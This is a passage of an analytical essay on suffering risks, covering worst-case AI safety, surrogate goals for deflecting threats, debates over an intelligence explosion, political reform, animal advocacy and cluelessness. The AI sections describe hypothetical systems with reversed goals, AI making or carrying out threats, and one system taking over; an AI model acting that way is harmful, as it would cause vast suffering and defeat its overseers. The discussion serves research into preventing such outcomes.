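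A classical utilitarian would disagree, because the loss of an enormous happy population could matter as much as the creation of an enormous miserable one. For people who share the common view, suffering is the main thing at stake in the far future, but they still need to consider probabilities. If the worst case is unlikely enough, they should concentrate on suffering that is less severe but more likely.

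### Rozas's objections

Rozas thinks highly of *Avoiding the Worst* but would change three things, including the requirement that an s-risk involve unprecedented suffering. There is no clear point at which a bad future becomes an s-risk, and Rozas finds it too restrictive to exclude industrial animal farming. Rozas would include any possible future with substantial suffering. But that would cover nearly every war and epidemic, so the term would no longer identify anything that other charities and governments overlook.

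The objection to counting *total* suffering is stronger. Rozas imagines that we settle the universe and everyone has an amazing life, apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort. With enough people, the discomfort adds up to an astronomical total, so under Baumann's definition this wonderful future is a serious s-risk. Rozas considers counting average wellbeing instead, or the number of lives that are bad overall, but notes that these measures also have implications that are hard to accept. A simpler fix would be to count only severe suffering, which is what most suffering-focused views are about.

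Rozas also accuses Baumann of overlooking *fanaticism*, the implication that a sufficiently terrible outcome should dominate our decisions however unlikely it is. In the table, a worst case with a 0.01% chance supplied only 9% of expected suffering, but its share would be 99% if it contained a million units of suffering instead of a thousand. However low the probability, someone could imagine an outcome bad enough to dominate. Rozas admits that nobody yet has a good alternative to expected value, and suggests that people who reject fanaticism could work on risks that are less severe but more likely.

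If Baumann's estimate of one in a thousand is about right, he can avoid most of this objection, because acting on a probability that size is not fanatical. People buy insurance against less likely events. The objection becomes serious if the true probability is closer to one in a billion and the argument works only because the imagined future is so large.

### Making AI safe from the worst outcomes

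Advanced AI could contribute to both incidental and agential s-risks by running the simulations, carrying out the threats or giving a malevolent leader more power. Most AI safety research aims at *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably. Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* proposes aiming instead for systems that avoid s-risks even if they fall short in other ways. His *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* credits Lukas Gloor with the suggestion that this work should complement alignment.

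The difference matters because an AI system could do what its owners want and still cause enormous suffering, if the owners were cruel or did not care about the minds it used. Work on worst-case AI safety therefore aims to keep a system from creating suffering as a means to its goals. It also aims to stop conflicts from escalating, by giving others no reason to threaten the system with terrible outcomes and by preventing the system from making or carrying out such threats itself. Baumann thinks these aims may be easier to achieve than full alignment, since they require avoiding particular outcomes rather than capturing everything people value. He also expects them to stay neglected, because companies have a commercial reason to build AI that does what customers want but no similar reason to guard against remote catastrophes.

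Some people who worry about s-risks fear that a partly aligned system could be worse than an unaligned one. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would mostly ignore conscious beings, except when they were useful or in the way. But if a system had learned in detail what people value, an error that reversed its goal could make it pursue exactly what people most want to avoid, and a smaller error could make it create vast numbers of minds in terrible conditions.

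One commenter on Baumann's introduction argued that most of the expected harm comes from such near misses, which would not happen if nobody tried to align AI. Someone disagreed in a reply, arguing that a completely unaligned system could also cause suffering as a by-product or through conflict with other systems. They added that, since people are already working on alignment, *more* of that work might make a near miss either more or less likely. That seems right. The possibility of a near miss is a good reason to test for reversed goals and similar errors, but it doesn't justify opposing alignment research.

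Another commenter doubted that the two fields need separate methods, since the same algorithm can sort numbers or words. If researchers learned to give an AI any goal, they could give it the goal of avoiding s-risks. The reply was that in practice people will choose other goals. If so, the remaining problem is mostly what the people in charge want, which technical research cannot solve alone.

### Surrogate goals

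The most developed idea in this work is a way to deflect threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now put just as much pressure on her by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her.

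The sphere is a *surrogate goal*, something an agent comes to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. People can hardly rewrite their own desires like this, but designers might be able to build such a goal into an AI system. The surrogate goal is meant only to make a threat less harmful if someone carries it out. It would not stop extortion, because Alice may still hand over the money.

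For this to work, several conditions must hold:

- The surrogate must be rare enough not to distract Alice when nobody is threatening her.
- Bob must believe that she really cares about it, or he will threaten her life after all.
- Threatening the surrogate should be about as attractive as threatening the original goal. If it is more attractive, Alice invites extortion. If it is less attractive, Bob may punish her for making the change.

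The last condition is especially difficult to meet because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides will usually not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. It is even harder to meet with many agents. If each member of Alice's family chooses a different surrogate, Bob may go back to threatening her life because that puts pressure on all of them at once.

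Researchers have since tested surrogate goals on agents built from language models, trying to make them react to a threat to burn money as they would to a threat against the person they serve. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and adding software around the model worked better than instructions alone. It is harder to know whether a capable opponent would believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal and choose to threaten that instead.

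Most of this work is older than CRS. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) paper *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished work there in 2016, and dates Baumann's first post on it to 2017. CLR published that post on its blog in February 2018. Baumann's typology and his essays on worst-case AI safety also predate CRS, and the article on malevolence appeared in the year he co-founded CRS. CRS brought these ideas together in *Avoiding the Worst*, while the technical work on bargaining has continued mainly at CLR.

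### Vinding's doubts about an intelligence explosion

Vinding doubts that one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it would soon control the future, an assumption behind much of the worry about AI. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* (Vinding, 2022) begins by distinguishing intelligence as an individual's cognitive abilities from intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Achieving a goal such as building a rocket takes clever people, but also mines, factories, power stations and a huge stock of existing tools.

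In what he calls Model 1, human thinking is the main limit on technological progress. Once machines think better than we do, growth explodes, and the economy might double every few months or weeks. In Model 2, thinking is one bottleneck among many, so better software helps, but hardware, energy and manufacturing still limit growth. Vinding likewise argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even with a million times as many agents working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold progress back.

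Vinding prefers Model 2 because computers have outperformed people at some mental tasks for decades while growth has slowed. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but about 3% in the 2010s. By 2022, the fastest supercomputer was about a tenth as fast as the trend from 1993 to 2013 implied. Many machines, such as electric motors, are already close to the greatest efficiency physics allows. Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support.

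Commenters on Vinding's essay found weaknesses in its evidence. They noted that part of the fall in economic growth reflects slower population growth. One called the examples of efficient machines cherry-picked, since heat pumps, crops and computers are still far from their physical limits. Vinding replied that he had not meant the examples to be representative. He also says that each of his observations is weak evidence and that they are persuasive only together.

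If he is right that progress comes from a whole economy of people and machines, people who want to reduce suffering should focus less on the design of any single AI system and more on institutions, norms and values, which influence many actors at once. He also wants more research on how a gradual, widely shared transition could go wrong, for example by locking in bad values.

Later evidence counts against part of this picture. Vinding suggested in 2022 that a slowdown in hardware progress would probably slow software progress too. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported results on tasks, largely in software, whose length it measured by how long a skilled person would need. It found that the length of task AI could complete in half of its attempts had been doubling about every seven months. The best models at the time could complete tasks of about an hour,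 and later models can complete much longer ones.

Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, give Vinding's view some support. Each further gain in performance takes a larger increase in computing power and data, so the supply of chips and electricity can limit software progress, as he expects. However, better training methods loosen that limit by getting more out of the same hardware.

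These findings suggest that Vinding was too confident about slow progress in AI software, but that his claim about the whole economy remains open. An economy that doubled every two months would grow by about 6,300% a year, and software benchmarks don't measure whether factories and power grids could expand that fast.

Fast progress also does not imply that one system will take over. The leading system would have to pull away faster than its rivals could catch up or its opponents could stop it, and METR's figures do not measure this. Vinding's essay mentions Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, who expect AI to bring very rapid growth through many systems rather than one. If they are right, Vinding's emphasis on institutions still makes sense. But he favoured gradual scenarios partly because they leave more time to find helpful interventions, and rapid progress would take away much of that time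 even if no single system dominated.

Vinding's priorities rest on more than his forecast of growth. In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI pause*, he questions the common assumption that a future under human control would obviously be far better than one under AI control, and puts the odds near 50/50. He points to human moral failings and to competitive pressures that could exist in either future. He still agrees with supporters of a pause that the moral urgency is massive. But on this view, keeping humans in charge would not be enough to prevent an s-risk, and much would depend on what those humans valued and how they shared power.

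## What does CRS recommend doing now, and can anyone know that it helps?

If much depends on what people value and how they share power, politics is a natural place to start. In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding (2022) proposes choosing policies in two steps. First, we decide what policies should achieve by stating our values openly and arguing for them. Then we use evidence to judge which policies would best serve those values.

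Farm subsidies show why it helps to keep the steps apart. According to figures from 2019, the European Union spends roughly 30 billion euros a year on livestock subsidies, around a fifth of its budget. People who disagree about the subsidies may disagree about whether a pig's suffering counts, which calls for moral argument. Or they may disagree only about whether ending the subsidies would mean fewer pigs on farms, which calls for economic research.

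Vinding admits that politicians have reasons to stay vague. Opponents can attack clearly stated values, and a politician who promises to follow the evidence could be forced to support a policy that her own side hates. He replies that mass literacy once looked just as unrealistic as candid politics does now. But someone who learns to read benefits even if nobody else does, while a politician who is candid when others aren't may lose. Vinding is more convincing when he suggests starting in communities that already reward open-mindedness.

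### What the method recommends

Nobody can calculate how a voting system will affect suffering in a thousand years. Vinding therefore judges policies partly by three nearer-term aims: more cooperation, better values and a greater capacity to reduce suffering.

In his own moral view, preventing extreme suffering overrides any liberty, yet he defends the legal freedom to express any viewpoint. He argues that people need free speech to organise against oppressive rulers and to improve their values. Banning harmful views can also make people cling to them harder, and governments can easily use such bans against vulnerable groups. He does not think liberty includes a right to hurt animals. He wants to outlaw industries that make animals suffer for taste or fashion, and eventually to help wild animals on a large scale, as rabies vaccination already does.

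Vinding scores political reforms from −10 to 10 by how promising it would be to promote them now. Advancing liberal democracy gets 6, as does moving to proportional voting and parliamentary government, which he thinks makes bad leaders easier to remove. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot get 3, and giving more power to experts gets −3. The highest score, 7, goes to *sentiocracy*, which means giving animals and other sentient beings real representation in politics.

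These are rough personal estimates, and giving sentiocracy the top score seems inconsistent with his reasoning. He prefers liberal democracy to newer systems because so much evidence supports it, and there is far less evidence about sentiocracy. He ranks sentiocracy first because few people promote it, countries can adopt it gradually, and polls suggest the public is sympathetic.

Vinding also warns people who value liberty to be suspicious if the system they already favour turns out to be the best for reducing suffering. The warning applies to him too, since many people who do not share his ethics would also recommend the free speech and parliamentary democracy he favours. His evidence about war helps his case because it does not depend on his values. Democracies with proportional voting take part in fewer wars than other democracies, although other differences between the countries may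 explain this.

In *Improving our political system*, a CRS essay, Baumann (2020) also looks for a nearer target. He suggests aiming for a society that works well in 2100, because we cannot foresee the problems it will face.

Baumann also argues for agreeing on rules for space before anyone settles it. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply would take 8.6 years, so Earth could hardly stop an atrocity there. Any means of enforcement would have to be built into a colony from the start. He opposes letting owners do whatever they like in their own territory, and suggests other parties could have a veto over malicious uses.

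Critics replied that settlers in North America broke their treaties with native peoples once they wanted the resources, and that a colony will become harder to control as it stops needing help from home. Baumann later became more sceptical that large-scale settlement will happen soon. *Space governance*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends the field only sometimes, because how to make a difference is less clear than in the organisation's top areas.

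### Do people already care about animals?

The polls behind Vinding's support for sentiocracy also lead him to a cheaper proposal, which is to tell people how many others care about animals. He distinguishes private knowledge, where each person knows something but not what others know, from common knowledge, where everybody knows that everybody else knows it. Most young men in Saudi Arabia, for example, privately support women's right to work but will not say so until they learn that other young men agree. Vinding thinks concern for animals is similar, and cites these surveys:

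| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 67% agreed at least somewhat that an animal's right to live free of suffering is as important as a person's |
| United States, 2015 | 32% said animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation; 62% said they deserve some protection |
| United States, 2017 | Over 80% said farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do; almost half supported banning slaughterhouses |
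| United Kingdom, 2019 | 77% of meat eaters called vegetarianism ethical; 72% said the same of veganism |
| United States, 2021 | 93% believed chickens feel pain, 78% fish and 65% honeybees |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | 83% believed lobsters feel pain and 73% honeybees |

Rebecca Niemiec and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in January 2026 that supports both parts of his claim. They found that support for animal protection is widespread in the United States and that people systematically underestimate how much others support it. The Animal-Human Policy Center at Colorado State University, whose researchers led the study, calls this underestimation pluralistic ignorance. Faunalytics' *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States* describes an August 2024 survey on the same question of 2,074 US residents, recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants.

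These answers are much weaker evidence of how people will behave. In the 2017 survey, over 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice, yet almost half of the same sample supported closing the slaughterhouses. Vinding concludes that advocates should campaign for new laws rather than urge people to change their diets. But many respondents may never have thought about a ban and may have agreed with whatever sounded kind.

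Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* tested this in a survey of 700 Americans. Without being asked to explain their answer, 20.4% supported radical action against factory farming. Only 7.9% did after reading arguments on both sides and explaining their reasoning. The margins of error are wide, so the effect of reflection is uncertain, but both figures are far below half. In a second survey of 2,698 people, 15.7% supported a ban on slaughterhouses.

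Votes are stronger evidence than polls because they have consequences. The Dutch Party for the Animals, which Vinding calls uniquely successful, won 3.2% of the vote in 2017. That share understates concern for animals, since people vote on many issues at once, but it suggests that few voters put animals first.

Advocates could safely publicise the belief that animals feel pain, which large majorities share. Announcing that half the country wants to close slaughterhouses would be riskier, because a heavy defeat in a referendum would then make the lack of support common knowledge. These surveys have not shown that learning about other people's concern changes how anyone shops or votes. An experiment could test this by giving the true figures to a random half of a group and following both halves for a year.

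### Would wider concern last?

Publicising attitudes is one form of *moral circle expansion*, the effort to extend moral concern to neglected beings. Moral circle expansion is appealing as a long-term priority because animals and sentient machines could greatly outnumber humans in the future and would have no political power. Baumann adds in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that if advanced technology makes cruelty easy to avoid, a civilisation that cares only slightly about other minds might still spare most of them.

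The main doubt is whether the values people spread today will survive. *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* cites a simulation in which groups with different values competed and the ethnocentric ones tended to win. The result depends on the simulation's rules, but the danger is real, since people who sacrifice their own interests for others may lose ground to people who don't.

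Other critics think moral change mostly follows material change. In their view, tasty and affordable plant-based meat would help farmed animals more than any argument, because people find it easier to condemn a practice they no longer need. The two approaches can support each other, but if these critics are right, donors should fund food research before books on ethics.

Wider concern may also fail to reach the beings who need it most, since someone who comes to love pigs may feel nothing for insects or software. Vinding prefers arguments against *speciesism*, discrimination based on species, because they apply to every kind of sentient being. He cites a trial by the charity Vegan Outreach in which people ate fewer animal products after reading a booklet. The booklet on speciesism had the largest average effect, but the differences between booklets were not statistically significant, so the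 trial gives little reason to prefer one message. He also warns that hostile campaigning could provoke a backlash and leave society with worse values than before.

### Sentient machines

Vinding doubts that digital minds could be sentient. CRS leaves the question open, and its work with Sentient Futures covers digital minds as well as animals.

In practice the two positions recommend similar caution. *Reasoned Politics* proposes outlawing the creation of new forms of suffering, and cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants to ban research that risks creating artificial consciousness. The proposal also covers brain tissue grown in laboratories, where doubts about whether computers can be conscious don't apply. Vinding thinks such a law may be easier to pass than a ban on animal farming, since no large industry yet depends on what it would outlaw. He advises working with scientists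 and ethicists first, because public campaigning could look alarmist.

The disagreement matters more when people set priorities. If the chance that software can suffer is 1% rather than 50%, protecting it is worth a fiftieth as much, other things being equal. Someone with Vinding's doubts could support a precautionary law and still spend most of her time helping animals.

### Why not abolish suffering with biotechnology?

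The philosopher David Pearce wants humanity to use biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. Vinding accepts this as an ideal, provided it is the best way to minimise suffering, and credits Pearce with gradually leading him to focus on suffering. But in *Priorities for reducing suffering*, Vinding argues that a small number of dedicated people should put their effort elsewhere.

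One reason is that the main obstacle is probably political. Even if gene editing could prevent misery in every animal, people would have to want to use it. Another is that the worst futures contain a disproportionate share of expected suffering. Vinding compares this with tax collection, where a government concentrates on the rich because they have most of the money. A future in which Pearce's project succeeds is almost by definition not one of the worst, so completing the project a century earlier would do little about the worst futures. Vinding also worries that "abolishing suffering" sounds risky to many people, while reducing intense suffering sounds urgent.

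Pearce's supporters could answer the first point with the argument about plant-based meat: if a safe treatment made pain easier to prevent, more people might be willing to prevent it. The tax comparison is harder to answer, but it is incomplete because governments know how to tax the rich, while nobody has shown how to prevent an s-risk.

In *Why I don't prioritize consciousness research*, Vinding (2022) again argues that a lack of willingness is a greater obstacle than a lack of knowledge. He expects science to advance more predictably than values, so that an extra person makes less difference to it, and he thinks more people already work on it. Better knowledge of consciousness could also help someone cause suffering deliberately. These reasons may justify putting values first, but his proposed law needs some of this research, because legislators cannot ban machines that suffer without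 some way to identify them.

People also have to maintain their values over time. Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose* (2026) covers self-compassion, motivation, habits and relationships for readers who want to devote their lives to reducing extreme suffering.

### Cluelessness

Any plan to improve the long-term future depends on our being able to tell, at least roughly, which actions make it better. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025 because he no longer believed anyone could say whether work to reduce s-risks lowers or raises expected suffering. He had thought for six years that this work was the most important in the world, and had led CLR for most of that time.

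The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team, including Anthony DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that long-term effects are hard to predict and that CLR was probably unaware of many important considerations. They still thought CLR should continue. DiGiovanni wrote in 2025 that if his arguments about cluelessness are right, they undermine our reason to work on the causes that effective altruists favour.

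Cluelessness is more than ordinary uncertainty. A doctor may not know whether a drug will help a particular patient, but trial results can show that it helps more often than it harms. No such results exist for the far future, and most actions could plausibly make it better or worse. A campaign for animals might spread a concern that later protects digital minds, or it might provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off.

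Suppose, for illustration, that the campaign prevents between 1 and 10 units of expected suffering by spreading concern, and causes between 1 and 10 by provoking a backlash. Suppose also that no evidence favours any figure within either range. The net effect could then be anything from 9 units prevented to 9 units caused.

If we have no idea where in the range the truth lies, we can't just take the midpoint and call the effect zero. If the effect were zero, a single extra unit of certain benefit would be enough to justify the campaign. But the extra unit only moves the range, to between 10 units prevented and 8 caused, and we still can't say whether the campaign helps.

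The case for acting depends largely on whether a careful person must have a best guess about what helps. If she must, even a slight leaning towards benefit is a reason to act when the stakes are large. A defender of cluelessness can reply that such a leaning may reflect only which considerations the person happened to think of first. Choosing nearer aims does not avoid the problem, because a cooperative, well-run society in 2100 might prevent atrocities, or it might settle space sooner and multiply the number of beings who suffer.

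### Vinding's two replies

In his two 2025 essays, Vinding works out what would follow if we were clueless, though he is not convinced that we are. The first, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, suggests giving some weight to a moral view that counts only consequences we can realistically assess. Suppose we are 95% confident in a view that counts all consequences and 5% confident in the limited one. If we are clueless, only the limited view recommends anything, so Vinding thinks we should follow it, however little weight it has.

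To support the limited view, he gives the example of someone beside us who is in agony and whom we can easily help. He argues that we should help, even though we cannot foresee the effects in a thousand years. He adds that we can hardly have a duty to steer events we cannot steer. Brian Tomasik already divides his efforts similarly, devoting at least 40% of his resources to reducing suffering in the near term.

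Whether the argument works depends on how we combine the two views. If we set aside any view that gives no recommendation, we follow the limited view. But we could instead weight the effects by our confidence in each view and add them up. Suppose the one certain unit of benefit in the earlier example is the only effect we can foresee. The limited view then contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 in favour of the campaign. The full view contributes anything from 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 in favour to 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 against, so the total could still favour or oppose the campaign. Vinding's conclusion requires setting the full view aside, and he gives little argument for doing so.

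If it does abstain, the case for working on s-risks depends on how far into the future the limited view extends. In one of Vinding's illustrations, the population grows steadily while effects count for less the later they occur, and 99% of the value we can influence falls within 700 years. In another, people spread through space, and nearly all of that value falls within 10,000 years.

These periods would include many possible s-risks, but they depend on the discount rates he chose. If the population in the first illustration rises in a straight line from zero, a discount rate just under 1% a year gives 700 years, and 3% gives about 220. Neither number measures how far ahead we can predict the results of our actions, which in politics may be only a few decades. Work to keep a sadistic leader from gaining control of advanced AI within that time might still qualify, if we can tell that it makes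 that outcome less likely, but an attempt to shape the values of a civilisation spread across the galaxy would not.

The second essay, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, starts from character. Vinding imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale, and argues that a compassionate general would order them to stop, whatever the effects over the next million years. Vinding extends this to effectiveness, arguing that someone who can save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive shows more compassion by saving the 1,000.

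This reply gives a good reason not to become indifferent, but little support for s-risk research. In both examples the victims are in front of us and we know how to help them. Vinding also thinks a virtuous donor would prefer a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering to one picked at random, and no organisation can yet show a record of preventing s-risks. Compassion for future victims might lead someone to study whether prevention is possible, but it isn't evidence that the study will help them.

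Clifton likewise shifted part of his time to leading animal welfare funding at the grantmaker Polaris Ventures. He thought this work was more likely to be justified than what he had been doing, though cluelessness might undermine it too.
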